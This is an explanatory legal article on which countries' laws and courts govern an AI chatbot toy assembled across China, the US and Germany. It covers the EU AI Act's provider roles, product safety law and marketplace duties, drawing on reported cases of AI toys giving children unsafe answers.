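# Which Jurisdiction Answers for an AI Product Assembled Across Three Countries

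## The companies behind an AI product and the three kinds of jurisdiction

An AI product is a device or service that relies on an artificial intelligence model for part of what it does. Often one company trains the model, another builds the device and connects it to the model, and a third sells the result to the public. When these companies are in different countries, each country has some claim to regulate the product. Someone injured by the product may then have to work out which company to sue, in which country's courts, and under which country's law. Lawyers treat these as questions of jurisdiction, which is a state's legal authority over people, things and conduct.

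No single country answers for the whole product. The country where it is sold sets most of the rules, including rules for companies that have no office there. That country's power is weakest in enforcement, when a distant company has to be made to comply or pay.

### A talking bear in three variants

In an invented example, a company in Shenzhen, in southern China, assembles a talking teddy bear for young children. The bear contains a microphone, a loudspeaker and a cheap chip. A company in California hosts the large language model that generates the bear's conversation, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. The bear reaches the model over the internet through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one company's software send requests to another's. This arrangement is called API access. A parent in Germany buys the bear.

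The Californian company is the model developer, the Shenzhen company is the hardware maker, and whoever offers the finished bear to the parent is the seller. The seller's identity and location matter a great deal, so the example comes in three variants:

- Variant A: a German retailer imports the bear and sells it under the hardware maker's brand.
- Variant B: the German retailer imports the same bear and sells it under its own brand.
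- Variant C: the parent orders the bear from a Chinese seller on a marketplace, a website on which other companies sell, such as Amazon or eBay. The parcel travels from China to the parent's door, and no German company ever owns the bear.

In variants A and B the retailer is also the importer, the company that first brings the product onto the market, and it has premises, stock and a bank account in Germany. The variants differ only in the name on the box. The name matters because some laws treat a company that sells a product under its own name as the product's maker, and because it can help decide who counts as the "provider" under the EU's AI Act.

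Real toys come close to this. Kumma, a $99 bear from the Singapore-based company FoloToy, ran on an OpenAI model when testers examined it for *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), the annual toy report of the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund. It talked about sex at length and told the testers where to find knives and matches. Variant C has many parallels. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reported at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. A coalition of child safety groups counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Many of those listings promoted a toy for three-year-olds while giving an age setting of 16 to 18. Amazon replied that it requires third-party sellers' products to comply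 with applicable laws, which leaves open who checks that they do.

### One exchange, from microphone to loudspeaker

Suppose a four-year-old in Leipzig asks the bear where the matches are. The microphone records the question, and the chip sends the recording over the family's wifi to a server that the hardware maker runs or rents. Software then turns the speech into text. The hardware maker may outsource this step. *You've Got A Friend In Me* (2025) cites a PIRG finding that toy companies use outside contractors for transcription.

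The hardware maker's server then adds a standing instruction, something like "you are a friendly bear talking to a small child, keep to safe subjects", along with the recent conversation. It sends the bundle to the model developer's server in California, with a key that identifies the hardware maker's account. The model produces a reply as text. Back on the hardware maker's server, a filter may check the reply before other software turns it into speech, and the bear plays the sound. (Designs vary, and some toys may contact the model developer directly.)

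The hardware maker controls most of this. It picks the model, writes the instruction, sets the filter and can read the transcripts. But it cannot look inside the model and may not know how the developer's next update will change the bear's answers.

The model developer controls the model and sees text arriving from an account. It may not know that the speaker is four unless the instruction mentions it, or that the bear is in Germany, since the requests come from the hardware maker's server. It may not even know that the customer makes toys. When PIRG tested the sign-up process for developers, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions", according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*; only Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use its models.

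The retailer decides whether to sell the bear and sees orders, returns and complaints, but not conversations with the bear. It should test a sample, but a five-minute test might miss the problem. Daily Voice reports that in PIRG's 2026 tests of seven toys, the safety filters of two became less reliable as the conversation went on. A marketplace sees the listing, the payment and the seller's account. Other companies may see more than the retailer. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews children's media, found that makers of AI toys often share voice recordings and transcripts with third parties or use them to train models.

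In the standard account of this problem, *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh describe AI products as the work of several interdependent companies connected by flows of data. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) builds on that account and concludes that no single company in the chain fully understands how the whole works. Model developers know how their models typically fail but not how they will eventually be used. The companies that adapt a model for a particular use (here, the hardware maker) know that use but are often smaller and less technically capable.

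Reed and colleagues give three reasons why companies further down the chain may never learn of a risk. The company that created the risk may keep it confidential for commercial reasons, or may not know that it created it. The risk may also arise only when two companies' technologies interact, in which case neither could have found it alone. Reed and colleagues are writing mainly about regulated businesses such as banks, which employ people to question suppliers, whereas a parent buying a toy bear has much less information.

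Sometimes the companies do not agree on who is in the chain. Alilo, a Shenzhen company, makes a talking bunny that it has advertised as running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain. An intermediary that resells access would explain both statements, but that is a guess. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a harder case from November 2026. A £75 plush toy on sale online in the UK had answered a reporter's question about the word "sexual" with "I can't help with killing you". The BBC asked the website that sold the toy, industry insiders and companies it suspected of making it, but could not find the maker.

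Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, traced these chains by extracting business relationships from over 13,000 public documents. They started from 36 large model developers and used automated searches and a language model. Their network contains about 9,700 organisations, but it omits private deals and is most complete around the large developers. A toymaker that opened an account with an email address and a credit card would probably not appear in it, so an authority that wants to know whose model is inside a product like the bear will usually have to ask the hardware maker.

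### API access and open-weight models

The hardware maker could also have used an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download and run. The child might notice no difference, but different companies would hold the practical powers over the bear.

| | API access | Open-weight model on the hardware maker's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the model | The model developer. The hardware maker can change its instructions and filters, plus whatever adjustments the developer offers. | The hardware maker, on its own copy |
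| Who can monitor its use | Both companies, each for the part that passes through its servers | The hardware maker alone |
| Who can withdraw it | The model developer, by closing the account | The hardware maker. The developer can stop offering downloads but cannot switch off existing copies. |

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why the distance can grow so large with a general-purpose model. Another company can fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose) without knowing how the original developer built it, and the developer may not know that this has happened, or why. If the hardware maker fine-tuned an open-weight model in Shenzhen, the Californian company would have no technical means of correcting the bear's answers.

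Control over API access gives the developer real power over the hardware maker, though less than the table might suggest. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reported that OpenAI suspended FoloToy in November 2025 for violating its policies. FoloToy then said on its website that the bear ran on Coze, a platform of the Chinese company ByteDance, according to AFP. By December, FoloToy's chief executive was telling NBC News that the company's toys ran partly on OpenAI's newer GPT-5, while OpenAI said that FoloToy was still banned; *AI toys for kids* (2025) quotes both. A developer can close an account, but the hardware maker can switch the same bear to another model, perhaps one from a different country, and the developer may have trouble telling whether its own model is still in use.

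FoloToy's bear, Kumma, improved in PIRG's 2026 tests. It cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, while Alilo's bunny again gave sexually explicit answers. The comparison cannot show whether Kumma improved because of the hardware maker's own filters or because of a change of model. FoloToy says it keeps testing and refining its systems, but the bear's model had also changed at least once since the earlier tests.

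### The powers to make rules, to judge and to enforce

A state's jurisdiction comes in three kinds, and a state can easily have one without another.

The power to make rules lets a country set requirements for conduct. For example, Germany can require, largely through EU law, that a toy bear sold to German families meet European safety standards, wherever it is made.

The power to judge is the power of a state's courts to hear a case. A German court may be able to hear the family's claim against the Shenzhen company because the child was injured in Germany.

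The power to enforce is the power to compel obedience by seizing goods or money, closing premises or arresting people. German officials can seize bears in a Hamburg warehouse but not in the Shenzhen factory.

Much of the power to make rules is uncontroversial. China can regulate the factory because it stands on Chinese soil, the United States can regulate a company in California, and Germany can set conditions for goods that enter its market. All three can do so at once, and complying with one country's rules generally does not excuse breaking another's. Rules for conduct that takes place entirely abroad, such as how the Californian company trains its model, are harder to justify. States base these rules on the conduct's effects, since a state has a legitimate interest in preventing harm at home even when the conduct that causes it happens abroad. Without this basis for jurisdiction, a company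 could escape a country's rules by working just across the border while still selling to the people those rules protect.

The classic authority is the *Lotus* case. In 1926 the *Lotus*, a French steamer, struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight people on the Turkish ship died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch, and France objected. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, a forerunner of the International Court of Justice, sided with Turkey because the officer's conduct had taken effect on a Turkish ship. (Treaties later changed the rule for collisions at sea.) The court also held, however, that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless international law permits it, for example through a treaty. Turkey could try the officer because he had come ashore in Turkey, but its police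 could not have gone to France to arrest him.

A more recent case is closer to the bear's. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice considered agreements between Intel, a Californian chipmaker, and Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, about chips for delivery in China. It accepted that the European Commission could apply EU competition law to the agreements because they could foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. The case concerned competition law, not product safety, and states still disagree about how strong or direct an effect must be. But if a model developer knew where its customer sold the toys, it would have trouble arguing that it had only a remote connection to a toy in Leipzig that speaks its model's text.

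None of this lets German officials act in China or California without consent. They can write to the hardware maker and ask Chinese authorities for help, but those authorities may refuse. Acting alone, German officials can reach the retailer, its stock and its bank account in variants A and B. In variant C, they may be able to reach only the parcel at customs and whatever presence the marketplace has in the EU, and a fine against the Chinese seller may go unpaid.

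### Regulators' orders, private claims and applicable law

If the bear tells the child where the matches are and the child gets burned, two kinds of proceeding may follow. A regulator can order the retailer to stop selling the bear, require a recall or impose a fine. It acts for the public and applies its own state's rules, so a German market authority does not enforce Chinese toy law. Any fine goes to the state, so the family ordinarily has to bring a private claim against one or more of the companies to get compensation.

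A court hearing a private claim may have to decide it under another country's law. The law it uses to decide the claim is called the applicable law. If the family sued the model developer in California, the court there might conclude that German law governs an injury that a child suffered in Germany. It would then hear argument about German law while following its own procedure. The applicable law can determine the outcome, because countries differ on what the injured person must prove and which losses can be compensated.

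*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the real example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. Although the dispute involved only one man, one American company and one false statement, it raised the questions of which court could hear the claim and which law would govern it. The claim did not go ahead, so no court answered them. Tran also imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives false health information, the local company's liability is relatively clear, but the foreign model developer's is unsettled. The bear's family could face the same imbalance, because the company easiest to sue may be the retailer, which never saw the conversation.

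OpenAI suspended FoloToy, a customer, under its own policies, not through a regulator's order or a private claim. The suspension took effect across borders without a court's involvement or a foreign government's consent, which a German authority could not have achieved. But OpenAI owed German families no explanation of when it would use that power.

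## AI laws: which company counts as the provider

The European Union's main AI law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Most of its duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system (or has one developed) and markets it under its own name. A lawyer advising any of the companies involved with the bear would check, in order, whether the Act applies to the company (Article 2), what role the company has (Article 3), whether the system is high-risk (Article 6), and what duties follow.

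The Act plainly applies to the bear, but it is much harder to say whether the bear is high-risk. That classification matters little before August 2028, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules for products until then.

### Scope: systems and models

The Act applies to any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is, under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also applies to a provider outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. A bear on sale in Germany that talks to a child in Leipzig meets both tests. Importers and distributors come under the Act too. The family has no duties, because the Act leaves out people who use AI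 for purely personal purposes. (A nursery that bought the same bear would be a "deployer", an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.)

The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately, and the bear involves one of each. The Californian company's language model is a general-purpose AI model, which means it can do a wide range of tasks and go into many different products. The AI system is everything that turns the child's question into a spoken answer, including the model. The hardware maker put that system together. So the bear can have two providers, one for the model and one for the system, and they answer to different regulators.

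### Roles in the three variants

The model developer has the same role in every case, but the other companies' roles depend on whose name is on the box and whether anyone in the EU imports the bear.

| | Variant A: hardware maker's brand | Variant B: retailer's brand | Variant C: direct from a Chinese seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of the model | Provider of the model | Provider of the model |
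| Hardware maker | Provider of the system | Probably not a provider | Provider of the system, if the bear carries its brand |
| German retailer | Importer | Probably provider of the system | Not involved |
| Chinese seller | Not involved | Not involved | Probably a distributor |

In variant A the hardware maker is the provider, because it developed the system and its brand is on the bear. The retailer is the importer, which the Act defines as someone in the EU who places on the market an AI system carrying the name or trademark of someone outside the EU.

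In variant B the retailer no longer fits that definition, even though it still brings the bears into Germany, because it sells them under its own name. If it ordered a bear to its own specification, it had an AI system developed and is clearly the provider. If it picked a finished bear from a catalogue and added its logo, it could argue that it did not have the system developed. But then the bear might have no provider, since the hardware maker does not market it in the EU under its own name. EU product law has long treated own-brand sellers as manufacturers, and a court would probably read the AI Act the same way.

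Variant C has no importer, because an importer must be in the EU and no EU company handles the sale. The parent does not count, since buying a toy for one's child is not a commercial activity. The hardware maker could argue that it sold the bears in China and that the seller exported them on its own initiative. That argument is weak if the hardware maker's server answers every question from Leipzig. The Chinese seller is probably a distributor, since the Act does not require distributors to be in a particular place. A marketplace that only hosts the listing does not supply an AI system, so it has none of these roles, though it has duties under other laws.

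### Whether a talking toy is high-risk

High-risk systems must meet detailed requirements on risk management, training data, documentation and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because of the product it is part of or because of its intended use.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the product route has two conditions, both of which must be met. The AI system must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it before sale. Toys are among the regulated products.

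One could argue that the whole talking bear is both an AI system and a toy, which would satisfy the condition about products. The hardware maker would reply that the toy is a plush bear and the AI system is just a component, and that a component counts only if it is a safety component. The Omnibus added that a system is a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, but not if it serves only convenience, user assistance or similar purposes unrelated to safety.

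Conversation is entertainment, which favours the hardware maker. But a bear that tells a four-year-old where to find matches has arguably malfunctioned in a way that could get the child burned. The case is stronger for the filter, if it is an AI system, because its whole purpose is to keep dangerous answers from the child, which looks like a safety function. It would be odd if a company could avoid the high-risk rules by leaving the filter out, and the rule about dangerous malfunctions may prevent that. Dividing the work among several servers probably would not avoid those rules either. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat a split system as a whole to prevent circumvention.

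The condition about independent assessment is no easier to interpret. A toy manufacturer can generally assess its own toy if it has followed harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance) for all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise, an independent body has to examine the toy. On a narrow reading, a bear that qualifies for self-assessment is never high-risk. Yet the amended Article 43 lets manufacturers of high-risk products keep an existing option to self-assess if they also follow standards covering the AI requirements. That provision would have little point if self-assessment always took a product out of the high-risk category.

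Having wifi does not by itself make the bear high-risk. The Omnibus excludes a product from that category if it needs independent assessment only because of risks that do not affect health and safety, such as radio interference.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The law firm William Fry reads the drafts as a sign that the Commission is resisting pressure for a broad high-risk category. An ordinary chatting bear therefore seems more likely to fall outside that category, but a company that plans to sell one after August 2028 would be unwise to count on that.

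An AI system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes biometrics, education and employment. An ordinary bear has none of the listed uses. But if the hardware maker added a feature to detect sadness in the child's voice, the bear could become an emotion recognition system, which is on the list. The Act limits that term to systems that infer emotions from biometric data, so a bear that inferred the child's mood only from a transcript should not qualify.

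### Transparency duties and banned practices

A bear that is not high-risk still comes under Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The provider must design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A parent who has read the box will know, but a four-year-old may think the bear is alive. Under the Act's preamble, providers should take age into account when a system is meant for children. Small print on the packaging is probably not enough, and it is safer for the bear to tell the child in simple words that it is AI when they first talk.

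Article 50 also requires providers to mark synthetic audio, such as the bear's voice, in a form that machines can detect. The Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply. It is unclear how a mark would survive playback through a cheap loudspeaker.

These duties do not cover whether an answer is safe. A toy bear that says it is a computer could comply with Article 50 even if it then explains where to find matches.

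Article 5 comes closer to regulating content. It bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, if the aim or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, even if nobody intends the harm. The European Parliament has long used voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children as an example of what the Act forbids. A toy bear that dares a child to climb a bookcase and praises her for going higher is much closer to the ban than one that gives a bad answer to her question about matches, because the bad answer doesn't obviously exploit her age to change her behaviour.

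Bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover depictions, so they would not ordinarily apply to a toy that only talks about sex, as Kumma did when PIRG tested it.

Article 5 applies to anyone who places a banned system on the market, including an importer. In variant A, Article 5 is therefore one of the few parts of the AI Act that directly bind the German retailer today. The Act requires importers and distributors to check only high-risk systems, and the Article 50 duties relevant to the bear fall on its provider in Shenzhen.

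### How another company becomes the provider

A high-risk system can change providers after its launch. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other company takes over the role if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. A retailer might start with variant A and later switch to its own packaging. (The companies can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.)
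- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk. Suppose the hardware maker shuts down its servers, and a German firm revives the bears with a different model that the original conformity assessment did not foresee.
- It changes the purpose of a system so that the system becomes high-risk. A retailer might market an ordinary bear as a tool for diagnosing speech disorders, which could make it a medical device in need of independent assessment. Sales material helps to define a system's purpose under the Act, so new advertising might be enough.

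Article 25 does not determine who the provider is for a bear that is never high-risk. Only the general definition of a provider applies, so the uncertainty about own-brand sellers in variant B remains.

A separate rule covers product manufacturers. When a high-risk AI system is a safety component of a toy, the toy's manufacturer counts as the system's provider if the two are sold together under the manufacturer's name, or if the system is put into use under that name after the toy goes on sale. A toymaker could therefore become the provider of a safety filter that it bought ready-made from a Berlin software firm.

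When a company becomes the provider by rebranding a system, modifying it or giving it a new purpose, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must help the new one. Where relevant, the original provider must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The Omnibus specified these items and introduced fines for failing to provide them.

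The original provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This statement is easy to add, so many providers of ordinary systems will presumably include it. Trade secrets also remain protected, so companies may disagree about how much access is enough. The Californian company supplies a model, not a finished system, so its duties to the hardware maker come mainly from the rules on models and, for high-risk systems, from a required written agreement with suppliers.

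### Authorised representatives and the gap between them

An authorised representative gives European regulators someone to contact inside the EU. The Act requires non-EU providers of high-risk systems (Article 22) and general-purpose models (Article 54) to appoint one in writing before they supply the EU market.

Paul Friedl, writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, says the representative must verify that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation, keep it available for ten years, give regulators information on request and cooperate with their investigations. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and inform the authorities. An importer of a high-risk system must check that the provider has appointed a representative. Fines for failing to appoint one can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and regulators can also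 fine representatives.

The AI Act does not require a foreign provider to appoint an EU representative if its system is not high-risk. If the bear is only a talking toy with transparency duties, the Shenzhen company must meet those duties but needs no one in the EU to answer for them under the Act. Even if the bear is high-risk, the Article 22 requirement to appoint a representative is postponed to 2028. The Californian company ordinarily needs a representative now, although it did not design the toy. Product safety law partly fills this gap by requiring an EU-based responsible person for each consumer product.

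Variant B largely avoids the problem. If the retailer counts as the provider, the company that owes the transparency duties has an address in Germany.

### The model developer

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model for regulators, give companies that build on it information about its capabilities and limitations, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). For the bear, the duty to inform companies that build on the model is the useful one. The hardware maker should learn from the model's developer in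 California what the model is bad at, but the retailer has no similar right.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as on the EU market if a company outside the EU builds it into a system and places that system on the EU market. The model's original developer counts as its provider. The Californian company therefore can't avoid that role by arguing that it sold API access to a customer in China and supplied nothing to Europe.

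The exception is when a developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including the use of its model in systems meant for the EU. The company that builds the model into its system and sells the system in the EU then becomes the model's provider. Tencent's licence for several of its Hunyuan models excludes the EU and forbids use there, which should meet this test. Meta's terms for its multimodal Llama 4 models withhold the licence from companies based in the EU but allow people there to use products containing the models. A Shenzhen toymaker could therefore sell a toy bear that runs on Llama 4 in Germany without breaching that restriction, and Meta would probably remain the model's provider.

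If the exclusion works, the hardware maker has to document training it never saw and summarise data it does not have. The rule ensures that every model used in the EU formally has a provider, but that provider may be unable to meet the obligations. The rule also matters only if the developer stays out of the EU market, because a company that already sells the same model to European customers is its provider anyway.

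A hardware maker could also become the provider of a model by modifying it. In the European Commission's view, this happens only if the change is significant, as indicated by whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

Suppose the hardware maker downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments). A common rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter per token, which gives:

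- Original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP
- One-third threshold: 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP
- Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens of child-friendly conversation: 6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The hardware maker would need about 50,000 times as much fine-tuning to reach the threshold. If it cannot find or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Its project would still be far below either. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently qualify. A company that does cross the threshold has to document only its own changes, unless the original model carried systemic risk.

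The amount of computing power used to fine-tune a model is a poor guide to how the change affects a toy's safety. A small amount of fine-tuning might make the model much safer or much more dangerous for a child while barely changing its general abilities. The hardware maker remains responsible for the bear as a system, but no one has to update the model's documentation to reflect the change. Responsibility is even less clear when the fine-tuning is done through the developer's API. The Commission suggests that control over the model's parameters may help decide who made the modification, which points towards the developer.

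Open-weight developers are also exempt from preparing the documentation and appointing a representative if their model has a genuinely free and open-source licence and carries no systemic risk. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. A bear built on such a model could therefore have a foreign model provider and a foreign system provider, neither with an AI Act representative in the EU.

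### Dates and regulators

The Omnibus left the Act with a long timetable:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; Commission enforcement against model providers, including fines |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of synthetic content by systems on the market before August 2026; the new bans on sexual material |
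| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including toys |

A new toy can therefore use an older model for some time before the model's developer has to comply. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, the model that Alilo advertised for its bunny, in July 2024, so the deadline for that model is August 2027.

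If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk bear in the EU before August 2028, it can keep selling that type afterwards without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. Replacing the language model might well count as a significant change, and FoloToy has replaced Kumma's at least once.

Only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the model rules. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive control over many AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model. The typical case is a chatbot that a developer runs on its own model. For these systems the AI Office can demand information, order access, impose fines and inspect business premises, though only premises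 in the EU.

The bear falls outside that arrangement because different companies made the model and the system. Even if the Californian company built its own bear, national authorities would supervise the toy under the exception for regulated products. So a German authority supervises the bear, and the AI Office supervises the model inside it. According to the European Commission, national authorities can ask the AI Office to request information about a model on their behalf. A German official investigating why the bear gave a dangerous answer may need that help, because the hardware maker may not know.

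### South Korea, California and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. It covers both companies that develop AI and companies that build it into products, so it applies directly to a foreign model developer. A company without an office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets a size threshold, such as total annual revenue of 1 trillion won, revenue of 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of a million Korean users a day.

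Korea's test thus depends mainly on the company's size, whereas the EU's depends on the type of AI. A large Californian developer would need a representative, but a small Shenzhen toymaker probably would not, even if its bear were high-risk. The maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. A large developer would probably comply more to protect its business in Korea than to avoid the fine.

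California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243 of 2025, instead binds the "operator", meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, keep a protocol for conversations about suicide and take extra precautions with users it knows are minors. The law exempts simple voice assistants that do not sustain a relationship with the user, but the operator of a bear that remembers the child's name and yesterday's game would have trouble claiming that exemption.

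The definition does not require the operator to be in California. A Shenzhen company that ran the bear's service for Californian families would probably be covered, and so would a foreign developer that offered its own companion app in California. A developer that only supplied API access to the toymaker probably would not be an operator. The law does not require a foreign operator to appoint a local representative.

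China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Their definition of a provider expressly includes companies that supply generative AI through an API, so a foreign model developer can fall within it. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China can have it blocked without the foreign company's cooperation.

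The Measures do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They therefore do not cover a bear sold only in Germany, even if the hardware maker assembles it in Shenzhen and runs its server there. If the company sold the same bear in Shanghai, it would have to meet China's content rules, and might have to replace the Californian model to do so.

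## Product safety and consumer law: duties of importers, sellers and marketplaces

Under the AI Act, the company with most of the duties for an ordinary talking bear may be in Shenzhen, with no representative in Europe. Under product safety law, if the manufacturer is abroad, the importer or another local company takes on duties that local authorities can enforce. This works badly when a foreign seller ships directly to a family, with no such company involved.

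### The EU's responsible person

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/988, has applied to consumer products since 13 December 2024. It prohibits placing a product on the EU market unless a company in the EU is responsible for it. (For toys this requirement comes from an older law, the Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019, but the core tasks are the same.) The responsible person can be:

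- the manufacturer, if it is in the EU
- the importer, if the manufacturer is not
- an authorised representative that the manufacturer has appointed in writing for these tasks
- failing all of these, a fulfilment service provider in the EU, meaning a company that stores, packs or ships goods it does not own.

The responsible person keeps the manufacturer's declaration that the toy complies, makes sure authorities can get the technical documentation, warns the authorities if it has reason to think the toy is dangerous, and helps fix the problem. Its name and address must be on the toy, its packaging, the parcel or an accompanying document.

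In variant A, the German retailer imports the bear under the hardware maker's brand and is the responsible person. As importer, it must also check before sale that the hardware maker has assessed the toy's safety and labelled it properly. In variant B, the retailer puts its own brand on the box, so it counts as the manufacturer under toy law and must assess the bear's safety, even though it does not run the server that supplies the bear's answers.

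Variant C is the difficult one. An online offer aimed at EU buyers counts as putting the toy on the EU market, so the bear needs a responsible person in the EU even if the seller is based in China. But if the parcel flies directly from Shenzhen to Leipzig, there is no importer or European warehouse to fill that role, only a representative if the hardware maker has appointed one. If it hasn't, the sale is illegal, but the bear may still reach the buyer, because about 4.6 billion low-value parcels entered the EU in 2024 and customs officers can open only a tiny share of them.

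The retailer also has a duty under EU consumer law that applies even when the product is safe. Under the Sale of Goods Directive of 2019, the seller of a connected product is ordinarily responsible for its digital services for at least two years, even if another company supplies them. If the hardware maker shuts down its server after six months and the bear stops talking, the parent can ask the German retailer to fix or replace it and, if that fails, to refund the price.

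### What marketplaces must do in the EU

The General Product Safety Regulation also gives marketplaces their own duties, which cover toys. A marketplace must register with Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous products, and name a contact for authorities. It must remove a dangerous product within two working days of an authority's order and deal with safety complaints within three. Its listing pages must have fields for the manufacturer and the responsible person. It must suspend sellers who frequently offer non-compliant products and tell buyers directly about recalls.

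Most of these duties begin with a complaint or an order. The marketplace must make sure that the seller has filled in the required fields, but it does not have to test the bear or its responses. An authority can extend a removal order to identical listings, but the order may not cover a new seller with a new description.

The Toy Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2025/2509, will tighten the checks on direct imports. It entered into force on 1 January 2026, but manufacturers do not have to follow its main rules until 1 August 2030. Every toy will then need a digital product passport, an online compliance record that buyers and authorities can open by scanning a code on the toy. Customs systems will be able to check that a passport exists before releasing the goods, which will make it much easier to stop toys without one, although a passport can still contain false information.

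### The United States: importers and the Amazon dispute

The US Consumer Product Safety Act defines a manufacturer as anyone who manufactures or imports a consumer product. An American retailer that imported the bear would therefore count as its manufacturer, even if another company's name were on the box. The retailer would have to certify that the bear meets the federal toy standard, based on tests by an approved laboratory. It would also have to promptly report any defect that could create a substantial risk of injury.

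This definition leaves unclear what happens when a foreign seller keeps its stock in Amazon's warehouses. Claims Journal's *Agency Puts Onus on Amazon for Sale of Hazardous Third-Party Products* (2024) describes the Fulfilled by Amazon program, in which other companies list products on Amazon's site and Amazon stores, packs and ships them. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) brought a case against Amazon in 2021 over products sold this way, including carbon monoxide detectors that didn't work and children's sleepwear that violated flammability standards.

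The dispute is over whether Amazon is a "distributor" under the Act. *CPSC Concludes Amazon Is a CPSA "Distributor"* (Arnold & Porter, 2024) explains that the CPSC based its case on the Act's definition of a distributor, which is essentially someone who receives a product in order to distribute it commercially. Amazon maintained that it was a logistics company, which the Act exempts if it only stores or transports goods for others. In July 2024 the CPSC decided unanimously that Amazon was a distributor and was legally responsible for recalling more than 400,000 products. A second order, in January 2025, set out what Amazon had to do.

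Amazon sued in federal court two months later. In its complaint, Amazon (2025) objected that the CPSC had pursued a single company instead of making a rule for all marketplaces, and quoted the agency's former acting chairman as saying that the statute was "not perfectly clear". This argument has some merit, since Congress wrote the definition in 1972. But the CPSC's reading fits a company that holds the goods, ships them to buyers and handles returns.

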